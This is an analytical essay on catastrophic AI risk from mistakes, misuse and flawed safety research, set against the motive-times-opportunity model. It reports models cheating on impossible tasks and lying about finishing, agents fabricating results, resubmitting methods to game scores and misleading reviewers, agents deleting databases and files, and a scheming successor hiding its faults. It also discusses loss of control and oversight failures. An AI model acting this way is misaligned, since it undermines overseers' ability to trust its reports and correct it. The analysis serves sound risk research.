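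Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. Suppose an agent's research contains 90 obvious errors, which reviewers catch, and 10 subtle ones, which they miss. Training on the reviewers' verdicts might reduce the obvious errors to 5 and leave the subtle ones untouched. The research would then contain fewer errors, but reviewers would catch only a third of them instead of 90%. If the training also rewards persuasive writing, the number of subtle errors could rise.

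Agents may also make mistakes that no human colleague would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. The file name is an example that is easy to understand in hindsight. A less obvious one is that models can sometimes identify who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a test could reveal its origin through clues that a human reviewer would never check.

Agents with the same training also tend to share errors, and they can produce more research than people have time to read carefully. As the body of research grows, so does the number of possible connections between results.

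Finally, for a system much more capable than people, a solution might rely on concepts that no human reviewer can follow. This reason is more speculative than the others and applies at a later stage.

Errors could spread further once agents design the measures of success as well as trying to score well on them. In an earlier project, described in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents looked for ways to train a strong model under a weaker model's supervision, using a measure of success that human researchers had devised. If an agent devised a subtly flawed measure, every later project that used it would inherit the flaw.

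### The error rates behind the argument

Bowkis and colleagues cite two error rates for current models on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 lied about finishing in 29% of samples.

OpenAI's system card confirms the second figure. Apollo measured it on one task, where GPT-5.4 had lied 7% of the time and GPT-5.3 Codex 10%. GPT-5.5 took no deceptive actions in Apollo's other tests for covert behaviour. The Claude figure comes from Anthropic's system card. Two summaries of that card, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* and *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7*, also give 45% and report that the rate fell to 12.5% when the model was told not to cheat in this way.

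These are failure rates on tasks designed to tempt a model into cheating, so they do not measure how often ordinary research contains errors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports a much lower rate for everyday work. In about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to. OpenAI's examples include making up research results, but the figure also covers other misconduct.

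The figures also don't show that errors escape notice. Testers knew that the impossible tasks had no honest solution, so they could easily recognise a false claim of success. The argument is about questions whose answers nobody knows, and there is no comparable error rate for those.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

The best evidence that agents can do useful safety research comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026). In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults in small open-weight models, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs and obeying disguised harmful requests.

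Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each for about half an hour on one processor, and shared the results. A separate program tested every trained model on three to five public tests and measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed. A rise from 60% to 90%, for example, closed three-quarters of the gap. The program combined these measurements by multiplying them and taking a root, so a method scored zero overall if even one test score failed to improve. It also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

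The agents made progress on all ten faults. For each one, the top-ranked method also improved the model's score on a test that the agents did not know about. The best methods mostly still worked in longer simulated conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. But the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

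These results do not contradict Bowkis and colleagues, because the tasks were unusually easy to check. People had already chosen the faults and validated the tests, so the agents only had to improve a score, not decide what a good score meant for a model's safety. Chen and colleagues cite the argument about hard-to-supervise work to explain why their tasks were comparatively safe to automate. The first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described the judge of each method as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human". The revised version drops that phrase and refers to benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance. The change is sensible, because fallible humans still choose the benchmarks. Their choice matters because, when the agents worked on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

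One experiment came closer to the plan in which each agent helps to align a more capable one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's alignment score to 65% with only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training scored 72%. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise scores on the same kind of simulated audit that produced these results, so they are weaker evidence than success on a hidden test.

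Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a lucky score, but in eight an agent tried to mislead the reviewer of its proposal. None of the 39 became a reported result. Claude Opus 4.8 itself confirmed the suspected cases, so the true rate could be higher.

### Does iteration correct the errors?

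Science often recovers from bad judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. The Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects many errors, but say it does so less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, the decisive test may be deploying the system, and a failure could be catastrophic before anyone can correct the theory.

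This is too pessimistic about errors that first show up in smaller failures. After Claude models broke into real organisations' systems, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. The incidents did serious but far from catastrophic harm, and they led Anthropic to correct its mistaken assessments.

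That kind of correction works only if a system's faults show while people can still fix them. A scheming successor would have reason to behave well until people could no longer fix it. Iteration may therefore correct many errors about reckless or clumsy systems but miss the error Bowkis and colleagues fear most, which is about a scheming one.

### Would human researchers do better?

Nobody has shown that safety research done by AI contains more undetected errors than comparable human research. Bowkis and colleagues give reasons to expect this, but some of those reasons could also count in favour of AI. If agents make different mistakes from people, a human reviewer may overlook those mistakes, but an agent may also notice something that every human researcher has missed. Agents are also easier to test in bulk. A developer can give a thousand copies of an agent the same problem and vary one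 detail at a time, which would be impractical with people.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest ways to measure how many errors reviewers miss. Non-experts could supervise agents working on problems that only an expert can check. Researchers could also give agents the records of finished projects whose results came out after the agents' training data ends. In both cases somebody knows the right answer, so researchers can count the missed errors.

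Leaving the work to people also has drawbacks. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and they say that a shortage of human time slows progress even on faults with good tests. If companies keep building more capable systems at the same pace, slower safety research could mean deploying those systems with fewer faults fixed.

### Can skill at checkable tasks carry over?

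Developers might train agents on research that people can check and hope that the agents also become good at research that people cannot check. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, where its predictions can be clearly scored. It might then understand models well enough to design a better test.

This could work, but it would be hard to confirm. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent will learn to predict bad measurements. To find out whether its new test is better, researchers would have to judge the same kind of work they were unable to judge before. The successes in Anthropic's study show that *trained models* behaved better on unfamiliar tests, but leave open whether the *research agents'* judgement extends to unfamiliar kinds of research.

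Another approach, scalable oversight, is meant to make hard work easier to check, often by breaking it into smaller questions. In a debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a conclusion until a person only has to judge the point that decides it. Bowkis and colleagues see two problems. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, such as how relevant an experiment on a weak model is to a strong one. And even if people answer every question correctly, they still have to combine the answers, which brings back the problem of the five studies. The first problem is less serious than it may sound, because breaking up a task helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. No existing method solves the second problem well.

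### Is this residual risk?

In this argument, a misaligned successor causes the catastrophe, so the risk may seem to belong under misaligned goals. If setting *M* to zero means that every AI system ever built will have good goals, the risk disappears by definition.

But a developer cannot assume that systems it has not built yet will have good goals. It can at most establish that its current research agents have them, and those agents' research helps determine whether it can establish the same about the next system. For the research agents, *M* is zero, so the motive-times-opportunity model implies that giving them more latitude adds no risk. Yet their honest errors could lead the developer to deploy a system for which *M* is high. This is a residual risk of giving the research agents latitude, even though someone assessing the deployed system would correctly call it misalignment.

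Bowkis and colleagues assume only that the agents are not scheming, which is a weaker condition than having good goals. An agent that cheats on a coding task or lies about finishing it may not be scheming, but it does have misaligned goals in the sense used here, so the two headline error rates are poor evidence about well-intentioned agents. The core of the argument does not depend on those rates, because an agent can choose a misleading test or overlook a shared assumption while trying as hard as it can to get the right answer.

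Whether giving such agents more latitude raises the overall risk depends on how likely the successor is to be misaligned and how likely the assessment is to miss it. If these probabilities are 20% and 5% with human researchers, the chance of deploying a misaligned successor by mistake is 1%. Agents that find better training methods might reduce the chance of misalignment to 5%. If their assessments miss it 10% of the time, twice as often as the human researchers' do, the risk still halves to 0.5%. But if they miss it 30% of the time, the risk rises to 1.5%, even though the successor is less likely to be misaligned. A misaligned successor deployed by mistake could also spoil later assessments, because it would help decide whether the next system was safe.

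## Whether these failures can reach catastrophic scale

Even an expensive accident is usually far from a catastrophe. Shah and colleagues call it "relatively implausible that a mistake by itself could lead to severe harm", meaning harm that would significantly damage humanity. They think mistakes are much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, and they leave mistakes out of the rest of their safety plan.

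### Why most accidents should stay small

Where attacks are likely, defenders already build protections to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, and Shah and colleagues expect these to stop a clumsy agent too. Where accidents are the main worry, as in a chemical plant, engineers test equipment and plan for failures. Shah and colleagues think such methods have made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely and should work about as well for AI error, provided people keep using them. They concede that this record looks good partly because they set a high bar for severe harm. They also think there are few places where a small number of actions could accidentally cause severe harm, so governments and companies could simply keep AI out of them.

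An attacker looks for weak points and keeps trying after being noticed, while an agent that makes an error does neither. Suppose a waterworks has 200 valves, and opening one particular pair together would poison the town. An agent that opens two valves at random has a one in 19,900 chance of picking that pair, but an attacker with the plans would choose it deliberately. If an engineer notices the agent's error and closes the valves, the agent will not try to reopen them.

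However, an AI agent's errors are often systematic. An agent looking for the cheapest way to raise the water pressure might compare thousands of combinations of valves. If its model of the waterworks doesn't account for contamination, a dangerous combination may look like the best choice, and a more thorough search makes the agent more likely to find it.

The argument about defences is also incomplete. Passwords and firewalls keep strangers out, but an agent needs valid credentials to do its job, and the agent at PocketOS used a credential to delete the database. Precautions against a disloyal insider would offer more protection. Shah and colleagues recommend these against misalignment, but a deployer who was sure that *M* was zero might not adopt them. The sceptical case therefore depends partly on precautions that seem unnecessary under the motive-times-opportunity model.

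Methods that work for human error may not work as well for AI error. Shah and colleagues point out that doctors and nurses pass on much important information by talking to each other, so an agent that sees only the digital records may miss it. An agent working on one small part of a large task may not know what the whole task is for, and an agent that puts the parts together may not know how each result was produced, and so may use it wrongly. Shah and colleagues compare this to the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, before which senior managers did not take low-level concerns seriously enough.

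A mistake could plausibly do severe harm in settings such as original research and military work. An AI doing original research might develop a harmful technology without realising the danger. In military work, the stakes are extreme, and competition may push countries to deploy AI despite the risks.

### What the accidents so far show

Reported accidents with AI agents have been local, which fits the sceptics' view. In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 postponed a season of the competition show *The Challenge* because the finished edit had disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relayed a claim by the newspaper Aftonbladet's sources that an AI agent with access to the production server had deleted it. TV4 disputes this and, after its own investigation, blamed "the human factor" and not AI. According to The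 Insider's Russian-language article *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's programme director says no AI agent acted independently and the main problem was a failed backup.

According to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*, the loss erased several hundred days of work and delayed the premiere from 22 November to 2027. The raw footage survived, so editors could start again. Even if an agent was responsible, the accident was serious for almost nobody beyond the production company and the broadcaster. The harm was similarly limited in another case TechRadar mentions, in which Claude Code deleted nearly 50,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds.

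This record counts against the most pessimistic estimates, but it is too short to rule out much else. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 50% a year, there would be a one in four chance of two years passing without one. The accidents also happened with agents that had only the freedom to act that agents are given now. A database agent's record is weak evidence of what would happen if the same model ran a port or a missile-warning system.

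### Apollo's three degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work at Apollo Research, are much more pessimistic. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* they argue that society will probably face a serious loss of control over AI eventually, even if researchers solve alignment. They distinguish three degrees:

| Degree | What happens | Approximate boundary |
|---|---|---|
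| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain | Below about $1.4 billion in damage |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, but only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | From $1.4 billion up to existential catastrophe |
| Strict loss of control | The worst possible and permanent harm, such as human extinction | Existential catastrophe |

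The lower boundary comes from a 2011 US government assessment of national risks, in which a cyberattack on data qualified as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation. They then reviewed 130 works on AI risk and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate a cost, of which eight were bounded and four were strict. None fell below $1.4 billion, so Stix and colleagues do not count today's database deletions as loss of control.

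The middle category, bounded loss of control, spans a very wide range of costs. They plot extinction at $550 trillion, almost 400,000 times the category's lower boundary. By cost alone, Chernobyl and the Covid-19 pandemic both fall between the two, but so does the CrowdStrike outage, which the insurance firm Parametrix estimated had cost large American companies $5.4 billion. A bounded loss of control would therefore not necessarily be a catastrophe.

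Cost also cannot distinguish a huge loss that ends in a day from one that nobody can stop. Stix and colleagues wanted to measure both severity and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but they used the same cost estimate for each. They acknowledge this difficulty and suggest research into cases where one is high and the other is low.

### The state of vulnerability

Stix and colleagues argue that AI systems will probably become more capable, and that companies and countries that put them in charge of important work will gain an advantage over those that hold back. They expect this pressure to deploy to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. People might create this state by giving the system too much freedom, or the system might create it by getting round its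 limits.

The software company that doubled its output shows that the pressure is real, but it may not be equally strong everywhere. Shah and colleagues note that American and Chinese leaders have affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. AI systems with good goals are also much less likely to deliberately get round their limits, so the state of vulnerability depends mostly on the people who decide how much latitude to grant them.

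The next step is the trigger for the disaster, which could be misalignment or what Stix and colleagues call a "pure malfunction", in which a system stops working as intended for some other reason. Their example is a fault in GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early language models. When users asked what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to, the model explained the word "distribute". The string was so rare that the model had never learned to use it.

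Finally, Stix and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out such malfunctions in advance, because people often don't know a fault is possible until it happens. Each change to a system or its surroundings also brings new risks. They conclude that "every deployment is a roll of the dice" unless somebody can guarantee that nothing will ever set off a disaster.

If every step of the argument holds, the motive-times-opportunity model is badly wrong, because good goals remove only one of the two triggers. Some malfunctions will almost certainly occur, but it is harder to show that they would lead to a catastrophe.

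The argument relies on two different meanings of "state of vulnerability". To show that a single malfunction is enough, it needs a state in which any malfunction would cause a loss of control. It is hard to believe that society will ever reach such a state. For example, an agent running a power grid could misspell a town's name in a report without causing a blackout. The state is likely only if it means that some malfunction could cause a loss of control. Society may well reach that state, but most malfunctions would still do little harm, as with "SolidGoldMagikarp".

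### How likely is "eventually"?

If the chance of a catastrophe is *p* in each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵀ

| Yearly chance | Within 10 years | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| One in a million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

All three risks would lead to a catastrophe "eventually", since any constant chance above zero approaches certainty over enough time. Their urgency depends on how large that chance is. A 63% chance within a century would be an emergency, while a 0.01% chance would be less pressing than many other dangers, and showing that the chance is above zero doesn't distinguish between the two. Stix and colleagues say that they are not estimating probabilities. Their advice to assume the worse outcome relies on the precautionary principle,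 which may be a good reason to prepare but doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is.

The yearly chance could also change. If it began at 1% and halved every year as engineers learned from smaller accidents, the total chance of a catastrophe would be only about 2%, no matter how many years passed. The yearly chance could also grow with use. If each new deployment brings a one in a million chance of catastrophe, the chance over a century is about 1% at 100 deployments a year, but 63% at 10,000 a year. The comparison with dice is therefore reasonable, but the danger depends on the chance of catastrophe per deployment and the number of deployments.

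### What would let an error become a catastrophe

A more useful estimate would start with the number of serious errors and ask how many could escalate. Several conditions make escalation more likely:

- Irreversibility: nobody can undo what the agent has done. TV4 still had its raw footage, but people cannot recall a missile.
- Speed: the damage is complete before anybody can step in.
- Tight coupling: when one part of a system fails, others that depend on it fail almost at once, because there is no slack between them.
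- Scale: the error affects something that a whole country or the world relies on, or it happens in many places at once.
- Failed recovery: the people and equipment needed to repair the damage are missing, overwhelmed or damaged themselves.

For example, suppose that well-intentioned agents make 10,000 serious errors a year, and that 1% of these do irreversible damage before anyone can stop them. If 1% of those spread beyond one organisation, and 1% of the ones that spread overwhelm recovery efforts, each error has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe is then about 1% a year, or about one per century on average.

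These conditions can also reinforce each other. A failure that spreads through the telephone network may cut off the engineers who need to repair it. If recovery then fails 20% of the time, the same errors produce a catastrophe every five years. Multiplying separate safety figures would underestimate this risk, as it did for the bank's three checking agents.

The conditions resemble a 2018 framework for global catastrophes that Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, recommend for thinking about AI. The framework covers which critical systems a disaster affects, how the harm spreads around the world, and how attempts to prevent or limit it fail. An assessment of an AI model alone would cover almost none of this.

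Recovery is a particular concern. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) reports that governments have no shared way of analysing a loss of control, and that the industry's safety frameworks set no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Much of the paper is about AI that evades people, which an AI with good goals wouldn't do. But a government that doesn't know when to declare an emergency will also be slow to respond when an AI causes harm by mistake.

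### Normal accidents and high reliability

In his influential book *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some serious accidents are inevitable, even in well-run systems, when those systems have both tight coupling and "interactive complexity", where small failures can combine in ways that nobody foresaw.

The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is his best-known example. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close the valve, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Believing that the reactor had too much water, they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

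Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies Perrow's theory to AI. He thinks we should assume that "normal AI accidents" will happen, because companies are adding fast and sometimes unpredictable agents to systems that were already complex. He and a colleague had developed scenarios for damaging AI incidents based on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters. The costs range from millions of dollars to billions or more, but he puts all these incidents well below a national or global catastrophe.

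Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and colleagues at Berkeley replied to Perrow that some organisations run dangerous technology with remarkably few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear plants, and found that these organisations train constantly, keep backup staff and equipment, encourage people to report their own mistakes, and let whoever knows most take charge in an emergency.

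An AI company could copy some of this. Well-intentioned agents might be excellent at reporting mistakes, since they have no career to protect. Other parts would be harder to copy. An aircraft carrier's crew can practise with the same equipment for years, but an agent's developer may replace its model every few months. Deployers also often give agents wide latitude to save money on the staff who provide the backup.

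An organisation can come close to disaster and still have a good safety record. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the history of American nuclear weapons and found more near misses than the official record suggested. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at one air base shot at a bear climbing the fence, mistaking it for an intruder. This set off alarms at other bases, and at one of them a wiring fault triggered the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway. Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow's view, but the officer's success is also evidence that people can interrupt a chain of errors if they have time.

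### When every part works

Nancy Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. In her account, a system is safe while it stays within certain limits, and an accident happens when nothing keeps it there. This can happen because a part breaks, but it can also happen when every part works as designed.

One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs shook as they unfolded, and the software registered the vibration as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Some vibration from the legs was normal, and the software responded to the signal as its programmers had specified. The designers had not accounted for how the vibration would affect the software.

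Barrett and colleagues use Leveson's method to look for ways that people could lose control of an AI system. An analyst lists the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part and what information comes back. The analyst then looks for unsafe commands and the reasons a person or an AI might give them. Barrett and colleagues stress that every AI system involved could work exactly as trained and still contribute to a disaster. Their analysis covers only a simple system with one controller, not groups of agents.

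Leveson's account both weakens and strengthens Apollo's argument. Stix and colleagues say that a loss of control is implausible unless something malfunctions, but on Leveson's account harm can occur even if no part malfunctions, so preventing malfunctions would not be enough to prevent harm. On the other hand, if an accident depends on the whole system, one malfunction should usually not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Engineers can add limits elsewhere in the system without anticipating every way an AI might fail.

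### Military warning, power grids and AI development

The conditions for escalation differ greatly from one use of AI to another:

| Condition | Missile warning | Power grid | AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Minutes to decide | Failures can spread in seconds | Usually slow, but copying a finished system is fast |
| Irreversibility | Nobody can recall a missile | People can usually restore power unless major equipment is damaged | High if a dangerous system spreads out of reach |
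| Coupling | One side's launch may trigger the other's | Power shifts to other lines when one fails | Each system may help to build and assess the next |
| Scale | Potentially global | Usually a region or country | Potentially global |
| Recovery | Very difficult after a nuclear exchange | Usually takes days | Unknown, and harder if the new system resists |

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet missile-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Historians disagree about how close this came to war, since Petrov could not have launched anything himself and his superiors might also have doubted the report.

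A well-intentioned agent in his place could make a disastrous error because of one wrong number. Suppose the chance of an attack on any given night is one in 100,000, and the satellites would certainly detect it. If they raise a false alarm one night in 1,000, the chance that an alarm signals a real attack is only about 1%. But if the designers have told the agent that false alarms occur one night in ten million, it will calculate a 99% chance. A second agent given the same figure would agree. Correcting the figure would change both agents' advice, so the error would come from a factual mistake rather than a misaligned goal.

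AI could also make this kind of error less likely. An agent could check the radar faster than a frightened officer and take into account that a real attack would probably be larger. Requiring a human to decide on any launch adds protection, but less than it seems to if that person has ten minutes and no information except the agent's assessment. Of the three uses in the table, missile warning seems to be where an ordinary mistake could most directly lead to a catastrophe, which is consistent with Shah and colleagues' exception for military work.

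Power grids are a better case for the sceptics. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into trees and switched off. Alarm software in the local control room had failed, so the operators did not realise what was happening. The failure spread quickly to other lines in the tightly coupled grid, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Estimates of the American cost ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion, but most people had electricity again within days.

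One reason they did is that simple protective devices disconnect lines and generators before a fault can destroy them. These devices work even when the control room misunderstands the situation, so they would also limit the damage from an AI agent's error. A blackout would be much worse if it destroyed many large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace. An agent that ran the grid but could not change the protective settings would probably cause, at worst, a blackout without that damage. If it also controlled those settings, a single false belief could lead it to overload the equipment and prevent it from disconnecting.

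If research agents used in AI development honestly misjudge a new system, their developer may deploy one that has misaligned goals. The sceptics' distinction between errors and attackers is then much less reassuring, because the new system can look for weak points and keep trying after people notice it. Carlsmith's point that a mistaken AI won't resist correction applies to the research agents but not to the system they helped to release.

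A harmful technology can also keep causing damage after the AI that developed it has stopped work. Shah and colleagues mention "mirror life", bacteria or other organisms whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Scientists have warned that such organisms might escape the defences that protect people, animals and plants against infection. Without that warning, an AI might have developed one without understanding the danger. It could stop as soon as somebody explained the danger, but the organism would continue to reproduce. Similarly, if a country launches missiles because of a false warning, the country it hits may retaliate even after the error is discovered.

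An agent's honest mistake is most dangerous when it starts a process that continues without the agent. Such mistakes are much less common than deleting files, but giving agents wide freedom to act in laboratories or weapons systems would make them more likely.

### Mass harm and extinction

Even the worst of these accidents might not threaten humanity's survival. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets out the steps that a sudden disaster would usually have to go through to do so: a hazard has serious effects, attempts to stop them fail and they spread widely, civilisation suffers a catastrophe, and people fail to preserve or rebuild what they would need for a viable future. Evidence for one step does not establish the others.

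Human extinction is especially hard to cause because people live in many places and can adapt. A months-long blackout across a continent would be a catastrophe, but most of the world would still have power. A nuclear war that began with a false alarm could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors. Stix and colleagues give a nuclear winter followed by a long collapse of agriculture as an example of an existential catastrophe, but going from a false alarm to that outcome would require several further steps.

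Sienicki and Sienicki count the permanent collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence over the future as existential outcomes, along with extinction. A misaligned successor or a self-spreading organism could plausibly lead to one of these outcomes, although each would have to overcome people's efforts to survive and recover. Most other mistakes by well-intentioned agents would probably not be that severe, which supports Carlsmith's view that ordinary AI failures rarely threaten civilisation as a whole.

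### Catastrophes that build up

That chain assumes a catastrophe that starts with one large event. Barrett and colleagues draw on the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and others to distinguish "decisive" loss of control, which is quick and obvious, from "accumulative" loss of control, in which threats and weaknesses build up until a trigger, which could be quite small, causes a collapse. Kulveit and colleagues describe another slow route, gradual disempowerment, in which people could lose their influence without any collapse.

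Speed matters much less here than the ability to recover, because people may have years to act. Suppose accidents involving AI agents disrupt a country's hospitals, banks and ports, and the country needs a year to recover from each one. If these accidents occur at random once a decade on average, there is about a 10% chance that another will happen before the country has recovered. If they occur twice a year on average, the chance is about 86%. The country would then rarely get back to normal, even though the accidents are no larger than before.

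Frequent accidents don't necessarily add up to a catastrophe, though. A thousand accidents costing $1 billion each would together cost more than Chernobyl, but spread over 50 years and many countries, they might be more like road accidents, which do enormous harm without threatening any country's survival. Jackson thinks frequent AI accidents could cancel out much or even all of the benefit of using AI. That would be a good reason to use less of it, but it would not by itself be a catastrophe.

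The danger is greater if each accident weakens an institution's ability to deal with the next. For example, a hospital may lose experienced staff after a series of failures and rely more on agents to do their work. An accident it could once have handled might then force it to close. A regulator that looked only for large accidents could miss this for years, so it would also need to track how long hospitals take to recover and whether they can still run without their agents.

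## What should replace the motive-times-opportunity model

A deployer deciding how much freedom to give an agent has to weigh all these dangers together. The product *M* × *O* is a poor guide to this decision for three reasons.

Long tasks, shared flaws, dishonest principals and faulty safety research can all cause harm even when an agent has no misaligned goal. The motive-times-opportunity model leaves out this harm because it puts the risk at zero whenever the agent's goals are good.

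The model also encourages people to treat motive and opportunity as independent. They estimate how much a lower *M* would reduce risk while holding *O* fixed, but deployers decide how much latitude to give an agent partly by how safe they think it is. Carlsmith wrote that deployers might "adjust their usage to reflect the degree of safety achieved". He counted this as a reason for hope, because it suggests people will hold back systems they know to be dangerous. But the same habit would lead them to give an agent more latitude once they trusted its goals, so lowering *M* can raise *O*.

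Finally, the motive-times-opportunity model includes only the AI's motives. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the harmful motive belonged to the people giving Claude its orders, and no test of Claude's goals would have revealed it.

### Shared goals and total trust

Decision theory gives a more precise reason to doubt that good goals are enough. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a person should delegate decisions to an AI. They argue that it depends on the AI's values, the accuracy of its beliefs, and its reach, meaning the actions available to it and therefore the kinds of decisions it will face.

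They begin with an AI that has exactly the person's values. A theorem that Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021 shows that she should be willing to hand over every possible decision only if she "totally trusts" its beliefs. For any quantity *X* and any number *t*, this requires

E[*X* | the AI expects *X* to be at least *t*] ≥ *t*

This means that if she learns the AI expects something to be worth at least *t*, she must then expect it to be worth at least *t* too. Suppose a hospital manager shares all her agent's values but knows that it overlooks patients' travel distances. When it expects a new schedule to be worth at least 10, she expects only 4. If the alternative is certain to be worth 7, the agent will choose the schedule, but she would prefer the alternative. She should keep that decision for herself, even though she and the agent share the same values.

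Few people could meet this condition for every decision, but they rarely need to. Herrmann and colleagues also show that delegating one kind of decision can make sense even if the agent's values differ somewhat from the person's, as when people pay a financial adviser fees they resent. An agent can therefore sometimes be given limited latitude without having good goals, but good goals alone don't justify unlimited latitude.

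### A formula with several triggers

A better formula for catastrophic risk can start with a single consequential action. An action is consequential if an agent takes it without prior human approval and an error in it could set off a catastrophe unless someone stopped or corrected it. Changing the protective settings on a power grid might count, but drafting an email usually would not.

Such an action could go wrong because of a misaligned goal, a mistake or delegated misuse. If these chances are small, adding them gives the approximate chance that any of the three will set off a catastrophe. Multiplying by the number of actions a year gives the danger before anybody intervenes, and multiplying again by the share that oversight misses gives the danger that remains:

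*R* ≈ *L* × (*m* + *e* + *u*) × *s*

- *R* is the expected number of catastrophes a year. When it is small, it is almost the same as the chance of at least one.
- *L* is the number of consequential actions that agents take each year, a rough measure of latitude.
- *m* is the average chance, per consequential action, that a misaligned goal sets off a catastrophe unless somebody intervenes.
- *e* is the same chance for a mistake.
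- *u* is the same chance for delegated misuse.
- *s* is the share of these events that people and their safeguards fail to notice, stop or correct in time.

The old *M* is now part of *m*. If there is a 10% chance that the agents have misaligned goals, and agents with such goals would set off a catastrophe with one in 10,000 of their consequential actions, *m* is 10 in a million.

In an invented example, a country's agents perform 1,000 consequential actions a year. The value of *m* is 10 in a million, *e* is 1 in a million, *u* is 2 in a million, and oversight misses 10%.

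| Situation | Actions a year | Chance per action | Share missed | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 13 in a million | 10% | 0.13% |
| After removing misaligned goals | 1,000 | 3 in a million | 10% | 0.03% |
| After deployers respond with more latitude and less checking | 10,000 | 3 in a million | 50% | 1.5% |

Removing misaligned goals cuts the risk by more than three-quarters. But if deployers respond by allowing ten times as many consequential actions, and oversight then misses half of what goes wrong, the risk rises to more than eleven times its original level.

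The risk increases because people give the agents more latitude and oversee them less after the goals improve, not because good goals are harmful. With the same wide latitude and weak oversight, agents that still had the original *m* would produce a yearly risk of 6.5%.

The risk per action that remains after oversight rises only slightly, from 1.3 to 1.5 in a million. Most of the increase in total risk comes from using the agents more, and ten times the use might bring ten times the benefit. A deployer could reasonably accept that trade-off if it alone bore the risk, but a catastrophe would also harm people who don't share in the benefit.

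### What the formula leaves out

Oversight is likely to miss more of the danger from misaligned goals and misuse than from mistakes, which nobody is trying to hide. If the country misses 30% of the danger from misaligned goals, 5% of that from mistakes and 50% of that from misuse, the yearly risk from the original 1,000 actions is 0.41%. Removing misaligned goals leaves about 0.11%, almost all of it from misuse, so checking more carefully for mistakes would barely reduce it.

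The formula also gives only an average, so it doesn't show the risk of many agents failing on the same day. Misaligned goals are likely to cluster too, because copies of one model will probably all have them or all lack them.

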